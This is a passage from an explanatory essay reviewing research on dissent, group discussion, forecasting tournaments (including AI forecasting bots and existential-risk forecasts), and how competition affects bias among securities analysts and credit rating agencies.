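Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on one expert's unchallenged advice, which suggests that a critic can be useful without having a better plan. It found no clear advantage over unchallenged advice for dialectical inquiry.

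The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that playing devil's advocate could replace real disagreement. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared groups in which someone sincerely disagreed with groups in which someone played one of several versions of the devil's advocate. Sincere dissent stimulated more original thinking than any version of devil's advocacy. Nemeth's research also suggested that a devil's advocate may lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already hold. Because they know the critic is playing a role, they may treat the criticism as a formality and feel afterwards that they have considered the other side.

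These findings are compatible because Schweiger and colleagues compared an appointed critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared an appointed critic with a sincere one. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) made both comparisons in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studying how far groups of managers and other employees favoured information that supported their initial preference. Real disagreement among members reduced this bias more than giving a like-minded group a devil's advocate did.

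Nemeth studied the thinking that dissent provoked, while Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied what people chose to read. Both should help a group decide well, but neither outcome shows whether the final decision was right.

Sincere dissent works better than an appointed devil's advocate, but a leader cannot order it. The leader can only choose people who hold different views and make it safe for them to say so, which is why freedom of expression matters here. Appointing official critics therefore does not fully make up for punishing sincere dissenters.

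### Talking before estimating

Many forecasting groups share their estimates before they agree on a figure. Three well-known experiments seem to disagree about whether this helps.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as the length of a border or the number of crimes in a year. The students worked in groups of twelve and gave five estimates for each question. Between rounds, some saw the others' estimates or the average estimate. These students' estimates moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate.

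Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, put 1,360 people into online groups of 40. Participants estimated quantities, such as the number of calories in a meal, then revised their answers after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to. When everyone had the same number of connections, the group's average became more accurate. When everyone was connected to one central person, the average moved towards that person's estimate, which could make it more or less accurate.

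The improvement occurred because people with more accurate first estimates tended to change them less. For example, three people might first estimate 100, 130 and 160 when the true value is 100.

| What happens after they share estimates | New estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes their mind | 100, 130, 160 | 130 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 115, 130, 145 | 130 |
| The same, but the most accurate person doesn't move | 100, 130, 145 | 125 |
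| The others move halfway to the person who said 160 | 130, 145, 160 | 145 |
| The others move halfway to the person who said 100 | 100, 115, 130 | 115 |

The second row resembles what happened in Zurich. The average is as wrong as before, but the estimates now range from 115 to 145, a range that no longer includes the true value. A decision-maker who used that range to measure uncertainty would be misled. But the average squared error of the three individuals falls from 1,500 to 1,050. The diversity prediction theorem implies that this error falls whenever estimates move closer together and their average stays the same. Sharing estimates can therefore make individual forecasts more accurate on average while making the group look more certain than it should.

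In these two experiments, people saw each other's numbers but not the reasons for them. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people could talk to each other. At a live event in Buenos Aires, more than 5,000 people answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Many then formed groups of five, discussed some of the questions for about a minute each and agreed on an answer. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

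Two features of this experiment probably explain the better result. First, group members could explain their reasoning. Someone who remembered how many storeys the tower has could explain how to estimate its height, whereas people who see only a number have to guess whether the person who gave it knew anything. Second, the groups did not hear each other, so a bad argument could mislead one group of five without spreading to the rest, and the groups' mistakes could still cancel out when the researchers averaged their answers. A single discussion among all 5,000 people might have led them to share one mistake.

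Group discussion did not improve accuracy in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, who borrowed the format from Buenos Aires. After reading a debate, groups of two to four people discussed the question for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. The members of each group had all read the same debate, so they may have had little to tell each other. Majority voting looked better. The researchers sorted individual judges into groups of three and counted what the majority would have said, which was correct 43% of the time before the judges read the debate and 62.5% afterwards. These judges mostly answered without consulting each other.

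A committee can copy both features by having its members write down their estimates before they speak, which preserves what each of them knows, and then explain their reasons. Better still, several small committees can do this separately and the government can average their answers, though averaging won't remove an error that all the committees share.

### From short tasks to policy

Participants in these experiments often get practice that governments don't. In the Taiwanese game, decision-makers saw the right answer after every round, and those with two advisers in the harder version improved to 58% correct in the last ten rounds. If people need dozens of rounds to learn which adviser to trust on which subject, results from the later rounds overstate how well ministers would do.

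In most of the paid games, as in the models, decision-makers know each adviser's bias. Vespa and Wilson displayed the biases on the screen.

Other simplifications probably make rivalry look less useful than it is. Advisers in most of these games already know the whole truth, so competition cannot encourage anyone to look for new evidence, which is the main benefit of opposed advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model. A rival also cannot discover that everyone has been asking the wrong question, because the experimenter has already chosen the question and the possible answers. The questions Carro and colleagues used were hard only because the subjects were unfamiliar, whereas a dispute about whether to close schools also requires people to combine many uncertain facts and make value judgements.

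The experiments are least informative about punishment for dissent. Asch's participants risked a few minutes of embarrassment in front of strangers, and players in the advice games were usually anonymous, whereas an official who contradicts a minister may lose their career. Ethics committees would not let researchers threaten participants with anything comparable, so experiments can show that mild social pressure silences people, but not how much more effectively a serious threat would silence them.

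## Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, contestants estimate the probability that an event will happen by a deadline, such as a president leaving office by December, and the organisers score the estimates once they know the outcome. Nobody knows the answers in advance, and contestants can look for evidence over weeks or months, so tournaments resemble real forecasting work much more closely than laboratory games do.

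Established experts may not want to enter tournaments. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier study in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. The experts were overconfident and struggled to outperform even simple statistical models. But Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to get their cooperation, so the public never learned whose judgement was good.

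### Five university teams

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a four-year tournament with public winners and losers. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions the intelligence agencies had chosen, on topics such as the price of Brent crude oil, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. Each team recruited its own forecasters and decided how to combine their answers. The teams submitted new probabilities every day, and IARPA ranked the teams by Brier score.

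The Good Judgment Project, based at the University of Pennsylvania, won the tournament. Over the first two years, its best methods of combining forecasts put the probability on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. They beat the plain average of the project's control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) quotes Tetlock's statement that the project also beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified information, by margins that remain classified. If so, the agencies had been relying on a closed group of experts whom newcomers could outperform.

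### Working alone or together

The project also experimented on its own forecasters, as Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. They randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to work alone, in teams or in prediction markets. In these markets, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. Team members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website. Some forecasters also received about 45 minutes of training that taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. In the second year, the project put its 60 best performers, about the top 2%, into five elite teams and called them superforecasters.

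The table shows average Brier scores in the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, so someone who says 50% on every yes-or-no question scores 0.50.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alone, untrained** | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| **Alone, trained** | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
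| **Team, untrained** | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| **Team, trained** | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| **Superforecasters** | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle period, training alone lowered the score by 8%, teamwork alone by 18%, and the two together by 28%. In the last week, untrained team members scored 38% lower than untrained people working alone, perhaps because they had more news to share by then.

In the first year, another group worked alone but could see the distribution of everyone else's forecasts. They did better than people who saw no one else's forecasts but worse than the teams, which suggests that other people's reasons are useful as well as their forecasts. Team members who posted more comments were somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.2, but this may be because well-informed people have more to say.

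These scores are for individuals, whereas *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* compares combined forecasts, using 261 events and more than 2,400 participants. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the forecasts that people submitted directly. But the teams' forecasts were more accurate than market prices once researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then corrected the result for typical errors. This is the closest the tournament came to a direct comparison of competition and cooperation, because traders gain from each other's mistakes while teammates have reason to correct them.

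The superforecasters' success was not just luck, since lucky forecasters would have slipped back towards the average in the second year, and the superforecasters did not. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, likewise found that skill was surprisingly consistent over time, and that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted it. However, the project had no comparison group of similar top performers working alone, so it is unclear how much the superforecasters gained from working together or from their flattering title. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary team members.

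Even good methods fail on some questions. In September 2011 the project's forecasters were asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best of them started at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and sensibly lowered their estimates as weeks passed without a death. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

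### How much came from rivalry

Tetlock and colleagues give rough figures for what produced the project's advantage:

| Source of the gain | Size | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| **Recruiting and keeping better forecasters** | 10% | Forecasters in other research programmes |
| **Training** | 10% | Untrained forecasters |
| **Teams or prediction markets** | 10% | People working alone |
| **Statistical combination** | 35% | A plain average |

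These figures have different baselines, so they cannot be added together. The largest gain came from the way the project combined forecasts, which included "extremizing", or pushing the group's probability away from 50%. Suppose three forecasters start at 50%, and each then finds a different, independent piece of evidence that raises their probability to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who knew all three pieces would multiply the odds and get 343 to 27, or 93%, so the average of 70% is too low. Extremizing by squaring the average odds gives 49 to 9, or about 84%, which is closer. If all three had read the same article, though, 70% would have been right and extremizing would have made the forecast overconfident.

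The tournament cannot show whether competition made anyone try harder, because every forecaster saw a leaderboard and every university had rivals. Team members also saw how other teams were doing. Pay, however, did not depend on accuracy. Forecasters who met the minimum workload received a flat $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, plus $100 if they had returned.

Competition helped to show which methods worked. When the project asked experts about putting its best forecasters into elite teams, some expected the teams to do very well, while others expected the forecasters' luck to run out or the title to make them overconfident. The scores supported the first group. In the second year, the superforecasters' average forecast beat the target that IARPA had set for the fourth. The losing teams also contributed a way to identify people who copy their teammates and evidence that averaging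 works best after correcting individual forecasts for over- or underconfidence. This benefit required several independent teams answering the same questions and a score that everyone accepted, but a ministry comparing rival policy advice usually has no such score.

### When contestants stop sharing

The Good Judgment Project's teams competed with each other, but their members lost no prize money by helping a teammate. On many public forecasting platforms, individuals compete directly, and anyone who explains a good forecast helps their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen quote a top-ten forecaster on one such platform, Metaculus, who commented less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that "it's better for me not to share". Five of Metaculus's ten highest-ranked forecasters commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they answered, although one commented on 60%. A tournament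 on AI progress, with $50,000 in prizes, had to start requiring at least three comments per participant.

Writing comments also takes time, and Sempere and Lawsen had no comparable platform without rankings, so they could not measure how much reasoning the incentives kept forecasters from sharing. Forecasters who share their reasoning can benefit, since other contestants may point out a mistake. But if generous forecasters help selfish ones and get nothing back, the selfish ones will tend to rise up the leaderboard.

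Scoring rules can also discourage forecasters from answering uncertain questions, which are often the ones a government most needs help with. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.09, on the usual scale from 0 to 1, would expect to worsen that average by answering any question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if they knew the probability exactly.

Good Judgment Open, a public platform that grew out of the project, used a rule that could reward large misstatements. Suppose a prime minister has a 10% chance of resigning in two weeks and will otherwise stay for the year. The rule averaged a forecaster's errors over the time the question was open. If the prime minister resigned, the first two weeks would be the whole question, but if not, they would count for only 2 weeks out of 52. The expected penalty for saying *p* during those weeks is therefore

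0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52)*p*²,

which is lowest when *p* is 0.74. A forecaster who believed 10% did best by saying 74%. Prizes for finishing in the top few places distort forecasts as well, for the reasons that the models of contests gave, although in Sempere and Lawsen's simulations the temptation shrank considerably after about ten questions.

The chance to profit from bets can also lead people to publish false information. In 2017 an unknown group called Delphi Analytica released what seems to have been a fake poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of a sitting US senator. The price of a bet on the senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. A political scientist who investigated thought the group mainly wanted to fool the press, and that profiting from bets was a secondary aim.

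Hoarding matters more for policy advice than for forecasts. A contest can produce an accurate number even if nobody explains it, but ministers need the reasons behind it. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that earlier tournaments did not assess the quality of explanations, and that policymakers find it hard to rely on an unexplained number from strangers recruited online.

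### Paying people to persuade

The institute tried to reward explanation in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. They forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats, along with many shorter-term developments. They worked in private at first, then spent months discussing their forecasts in online teams. Besides rewarding accuracy, the institute paid cash prizes to people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful, so anyone who withheld a good argument could miss out on a prize.

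Hardly any participants changed their minds during the tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. On extinction caused by AI, the median among AI experts fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament, while the superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap more than halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high. Karger doubts that this narrowing means much, since the forecasts were not independent and news during the tournament may have affected them. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

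Karger also describes arguments in which an expert would base a forecast on a philosopher's book, a superforecaster would reply that this was only one person's opinion, and neither would make progress. On other questions, someone pointed out a forgotten fact and the other person updated. Participants complained that replies could take more than a week and that many comments looked hastily written. Some wished they could have talked by phone.

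Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants mainly looked for evidence to support what they already believed, and did so more freely when a wrong forecast would not embarrass them for decades. Those most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

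Longer discussion did not resolve the disagreement about AI risk. In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in two groups, one worried about AI and one sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's view, came to understand each other's arguments well. They then looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that might narrow the disagreement, but even the best one would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the gap. Yet both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the worried group put the chance of a disaster from AI at 40% and the sceptics at 30%, so much of the dispute was about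 timing.

### How the forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the scores that September. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

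Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. A government can get this gain without any debate by collecting several forecasts and taking the median.

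Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's actual score on MATH (competition mathematics)** | Gave it 9.3% | Gave it 21.4% |
| **AI's actual score on MMLU (academic knowledge)** | Gave it 7.2% | Gave it 25% |
| **AI's actual score on QuALITY (reading long texts)** | Gave it 20.1% | Gave it 43.5% |
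| **AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025** | Gave it 2.3% | Gave it 8.6% |
| **Hydrogen from renewable power cost $7.50 per kg in 2024** | Expected $4.50 | Expected $3.50 |
| **Machines took 0.01 million tonnes of CO₂ from the air in 2024** | Expected 0.32 million | Expected 0.60 million |

In all six cases the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made them less wrong about climate technology and more wrong about AI. The two groups tied overall, but which one was more accurate depended on the subject, so a decision-maker who followed only the group with the better average would sometimes pick the worse forecast.

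The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term warnings to believe, but it found no significant correlation between short-term accuracy and long-term forecasts. A likely reason is that people who disagreed about 2100 mostly agreed about the next few years. Suppose worried people give an event a 60% chance of happening by 2030, and sceptics give it 50%. If it happens, the odds that the worried people are right rise by a factor of only 1.2. About twelve such independent events would all have to happen to turn even odds into nine to one.

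Long-term estimates can also depend heavily on how the question is presented. In a survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. After people saw examples of events with known low probabilities, the median fell to one in 30 million, though some had apparently just picked the lowest number on the list. As of 2024, the institute had not tested the effect of such examples on experts or superforecasters.

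Rivalry and open argument may therefore not settle a dispute about the distant future in time to act on it, even when people are paid to persuade each other. Debate can still show where the sides differ, and in the follow-up they differed largely over timing. Karger advises policymakers to check whether a decision would change if they used the other group's numbers. They can act without knowing who is right if the decision stays the same, but should be much less confident if it changes. The next large batch of questions will have answers in 2030.

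### AI forecasters

Many entrants in forecasting tournaments are now AI systems. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran a contest with 173 of these "bots", 297 questions and $50,000 in prizes, and compared the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 of the questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest comparison the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie (*p* = 0.935). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

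Other contests have had similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a probable tie between the two on the institute's own test. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in August bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of those bots.

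Skilled rivals to an official forecast may therefore become much easier to find, but more of them does not guarantee a better forecast. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, far more than the team of the ten best bots did.

Variety also seems to matter. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three AI models answer 202 questions from an earlier Metaculus contest. Each model made a forecast, read the other two models' forecasts and reasoning, and forecast again. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, while others contained three copies of one model. In some groups every model received the same background information, and in others each received a different part. The table shows the error of the group's median forecast, measured by log loss, which penalises confident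 mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. Always saying 50% would score 0.693.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Different models, same information** | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| **Different models, different information** | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| **Copies of one model, same information** | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| **Copies of one model, different information** | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

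Discussion reduced error by about 4% in groups of different models, but it did not help groups of identical models and may have made them slightly worse. Copies of a model probably make the same mistakes, so sharing their reasoning adds little information. The mixed groups also had lower error before discussion, as expected if different models make less correlated mistakes.

The evidence that discussion helps is fairly weak. Only one of the four results was statistically significant, and it would not have been if Schneider and Schramm had applied the usual correction for running four tests. The background information did not make the models' first forecasts significantly more accurate, so the experiment could not show whether discussion helps models pool what each knows.

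## Professional forecasters when competition rises or falls

Tournament organisers can choose to reward accuracy, but professional forecasters work for employers and clients who may want something else. Competition could therefore make them more honest or more eager to please. Comparing crowded fields with uncrowded ones does not show which effect competition has, because forecasters choose which fields to enter. Researchers have instead looked for natural experiments, real events that change the number of rivals in some cases but not others, almost at random.

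### When brokerage firms merge

Security analysts tend to overestimate companies' earnings per share for the coming year, partly because optimism brings their employers investment banking business. Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), in *Competition and Bias*, studied 15 mergers of brokerage firms between 1980 and 2005. If both firms have an analyst covering the same company, the merged firm rarely needs two. For example, Paine Webber and Kidder Peabody had a total of 101 analysts before Paine Webber bought Kidder in 1994, and 57 afterwards. Kidder's owner wanted to sell after a bond-trading scandal unrelated to how optimistic analysts were about any particular company.

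Hong and Kacperczyk studied 948 companies that both merging firms had covered. They measured bias as the average forecast minus actual earnings, as a percentage of the previous year's share price. They compared bias in the year before the merger with bias in the year after, then subtracted the change over the same period at unaffected companies with a similar size, valuation, recent share performance and number of analysts. Suppose bias rises from 2.80% to 3.03% at the affected companies and from 2.80% to 2.90% at the others. The estimated effect is then 0.23 − 0.10 = 0.13 percentage points, or 13 basis points.

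Affected companies lost about one analyst each. The bias of their average forecast rose by 13 basis points and that of their median forecast by 16, which Hong and Kacperczyk round to about 15. On a $40 share, this adds 6 cents to a typical overestimate of about $1.10. The overall effect is therefore small, and the 13-point figure is only significant at the 10% level. It is much larger for companies that had few analysts to begin with:

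| Analysts before the merger | Rise in bias of average forecast | Rise in bias of median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **5 or fewer** | 78 basis points | 96 basis points |
| **6 to 20** | 17 basis points | 20 basis points |
| **More than 20** | 3 basis points (not significant) | 7 basis points (not significant) |

Bias rose almost as much, by 11 or 12 basis points, among analysts at other brokerage firms, who had kept their jobs but lost a competitor. So even if the merged firms dismissed their less optimistic analysts, that probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Forecasts for companies that only one of the merging firms had covered showed no change in bias.

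A simple correlation would have missed most of this effect. Across large companies, having one fewer analyst is associated with at most 2 basis points more bias, and with no additional bias after controlling for lasting differences between companies. This is probably because analysts prefer to cover companies they feel positive about, so popular companies attract many analysts who are already optimistic, which hides how much competition reduces bias.

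Hong and Kacperczyk discuss two ways competition might reduce bias. One is that a larger group is more likely to include an independent analyst, whose honest forecast embarrasses the rest. Suppose each analyst has a 10% chance of being independent. Going from five analysts to four lowers the chance of including at least one independent analyst from 41% to 34%, while going from twenty to nineteen lowers it only from 88% to 86%. This would explain why losing an analyst matters most when there are few to begin with.

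The other is that silencing everyone costs more. If all the other analysts are hiding bad news, the one who reveals it can become famous, so a company has to offer each analyst enough to make up for giving up that chance. If the chance is worth $1 million, keeping five analysts quiet costs $5 million and keeping twenty quiet costs $20 million. (Companies pay in access and banking business, not usually in cash.)

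Meredith Whitney, then a little-known analyst, published a very negative report on Citibank in October 2007, and other analysts followed with the same bad news. Whitney became famous and later started an advisory business. Hong and Kacperczyk use the case to illustrate both mechanisms. But more than twenty analysts were already covering the bank, so even many competitors can stay quiet for some time.

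Optimistic analysts were more likely to move to a larger brokerage firm, even after allowing for accuracy, but this advantage shrank as more analysts covered the same companies. It disappeared at about 24 analysts, according to the estimates. Evidence of a similar pattern in demotions was weaker.

Companies can also make a forecast come true. Shore (2023), in *Living up to Analyst Expectations*, used brokerage mergers to study companies that lost an unusually optimistic or pessimistic analyst. When the loss raised or lowered the average forecast, the company's reported earnings moved by about as much in the same direction, through accounting adjustments. The gap between forecasts and reported earnings can therefore understate how optimistic analysts are. Hong and Kacperczyk found no change in earnings after the mergers they studied, so this problem probably does not explain their result.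 It is still a reason for caution about any forecast that its subjects can help to fulfil.

### Harder work or herding

Less competition might also change how hard analysts work and how closely they follow each other. Sun, Wang and Wei (2017), in *Does Competition Induce Hardworking or Herding?*, set out two opposite predictions about forecasts after a merger. Forecasts should become less accurate if competition makes analysts work harder, but more accurate if competition makes them herd to protect their careers, because after a merger they would rely more on their own information. The evidence fitted the first prediction better.

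The published version, *Does competition induce analyst effort?* (Wang, Sun and Wei, 2020), reports that after mergers, analysts followed fewer companies and moved away from those that spent heavily on research and development, which are presumably harder to understand. They also gave less weight to their own information when it was unfavourable. Their forecasts became more dispersed, although the models of forecasting contests predict less dispersion, because forecasters with fewer rivals should exaggerate less.

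*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* (2023) also uses brokerage mergers but finds strong evidence of herding, especially at companies that few analysts cover. The disagreement is partly over how to interpret the same pattern. In the 2023 study's model, forecasts spread out when a rival leaves if, and only if, forecasters have an incentive to herd. Wang and colleagues also found that forecasts spread out, but they attributed this to lower effort, based on the other changes in analysts' behaviour. Dispersion alone therefore cannot show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

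An analyst who leaves an industry typically stops covering about 15 of its 176 companies. But Merkley, Michaely and Pacelli (2017), in *Does the Scope of the Sell-Side Analyst Industry Matter?*, found that changes in the number of analysts in an industry also affected the bias and accuracy of forecasts for the other companies. Analysts compete for industry-wide rankings and jobs, and they learn from each other's reports. If forecasts for some of Hong and Kacperczyk's comparison companies also got worse for these reasons, their method would understate the effect of losing a competitor.

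By contrast, Jin cites a 2021 study by Guo and Mota of European rules that restricted the use of trading commissions to pay for research. The number of analysts fell, but the quality of their information improved, particularly for large companies that many analysts covered. This would fit Jin's estimate that the average forecast is best with about ten analysts, since large companies often have more. But the rules also changed how analysts earned money, so the improvement may not have come from having fewer of them.

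### A new source of forecasts

A merger removes a competitor with much the same incentives as the others, whereas Estimize, an open website founded in 2011, added competitors with different incentives. Investors, students, industry experts and others use it to forecast companies' earnings, often anonymously. Most of them don't need private meetings with managers or investment banking business, so companies have little to offer them.

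Over 90% of Estimize forecasts are for the current quarter, for which brokers' forecasts tend to be too low rather than too high. Companies like to announce earnings that beat expectations, so an analyst who wants to please them publishes a forecast that is slightly too low. Jame, Markov and Wolfe (2017), in *Does Crowdsourced Research Discipline Sell-Side Analysts?*, compared companies that Estimize contributors started covering in 2012 with similar companies that they did not cover. From 2009–2011 to 2013–2015, brokers' pessimism fell by 63% for the companies covered on Estimize and did not change significantly for the others.

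The details suggest that Estimize caused at least part of this fall:

- Pessimism fell most where few brokers already covered the company, as in the merger study.
- It fell where Estimize's own forecasts had been accurate and unbiased, and did not change where they had been most biased or least accurate.
- The effect was only about half as large, and not statistically significant, for companies that joined Estimize in 2013, which had an average of 2.5 contributors per quarter, compared with 11.7 for those that joined in 2012.
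- Brokers' longer-term forecasts and investment recommendations, for which Estimize offered little or no alternative, remained as biased as before. A general improvement in analysts' honesty should have affected these too.

Contributors chose which companies to cover, and they started with larger, faster-growing ones. Matching reduces the resulting differences between covered and uncovered companies but cannot remove them all, so the study provides weaker evidence than it would if Estimize had picked the companies at random.

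Jame, Markov and Wolfe's 2018 draft finds more support for the explanation that Estimize made brokers' bias easier to see than for the explanation that brokers learned from its forecasts, since bias fell more where more of the forecasts came from analysts close to management. The published version, *Can FinTech Competition Improve Sell-Side Research Quality?* (2021), reports a large reduction in bias but only a limited gain in accuracy. This is possible because a forecaster who stops deliberately forecasting low can still make large errors in either direction. Analysts who were more biased also responded by covering fewer of the companies on Estimize, so some of the improvement may have come from a change in who was forecasting.

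New competitors can drive out good analysts too. In a conference paper, Grennan examined competition from financial technology companies that use AI to analyse shares. Some analysts at brokers left the profession, and others moved to companies where these rivals were less active. Where the rivals were strong, the remaining analysts' forecasts became more biased and less accurate, apparently because more talented analysts had left. Investors could still have been better informed overall if the new services' analysis was good enough.

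### When a third credit rating agency grew

Credit rating agencies judge how likely companies and governments are to repay their debts. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business, and many policymakers hoped that a third agency would improve it. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used the expansion of Fitch, previously a much smaller agency, to test this. In 1997 Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the median industry, and by 2007 it issued about a third. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in property but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport.

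Becker and Milbourn compared industries as Fitch's share changed between 1995 and 2006, and found three signs that the older agencies' ratings got worse as that share grew. First, the ratings rose. A typical increase in Fitch's share went with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for between one in nine and one in five companies, depending on the method. Second, ratings became less correlated with the interest rates that investors demanded. Third, they became worse at predicting default.

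Credit rating agencies divide companies into "investment grade" and the riskier "speculative grade". In one analysis, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years when Fitch's share of ratings was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. If 0.5% of investment-grade companies defaulted, for example, about 3.9% of speculative-grade companies would default in the first case and 1.1% in the second, so an investor would learn much less from the label when Fitch's share was high.

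Figures from companies' accounts predicted default just as well when Fitch's share was high, which suggests that Fitch had not just grown fastest in industries where defaults were becoming harder to predict. Moody's and S&P rated almost all of these bonds whether or not the company paid, so companies also could not simply shop around for the agency that would rate them highest. Becker and Milbourn found further support when they predicted Fitch's later growth from its share in 1995, which could not reflect later events.

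*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relationship between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. If this result is right, the most direct evidence that competition inflated ratings no longer holds.

The effect may also depend on which competitor grows. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examines ratings of government debt from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study of ratings of insurance companies, which found that ratings became more informative because S&P entered a market with only one established agency.

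### Who pays, and how soon errors show

Becker and Milbourn suggest that rating agencies responded differently from analysts because of who pays them and how quickly people can check their work. A company that issues a bond usually pays for the rating and wants a high one. Agencies used to charge investors, but this became difficult once cheap photocopying made ratings easy to share. Institutional investors pay indirectly for analysts' research and have more reason to want accuracy. But analysts' employers also want companies' business, so the difference is only one of degree.

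Errors also take longer to show in ratings than in analysts' forecasts. An analyst's forecast for this year can be checked against the actual figure within months, but many bonds have ten or twenty years to run when an agency first rates them. In the meantime, an agency that inflates ratings to please its customers mainly risks its reputation, and competition can make that reputation less valuable. Suppose an inflated rating earns an agency an extra $1 million but has a 10% chance of eventually destroying its reputation. If the reputation is worth $20 million in future profits, the expected loss is $2 million, so the agency does better by rating honestly. If competition cuts those profits to $8 million, the expected loss falls to $0.8 million, which is less than the agency gains by inflating the rating.

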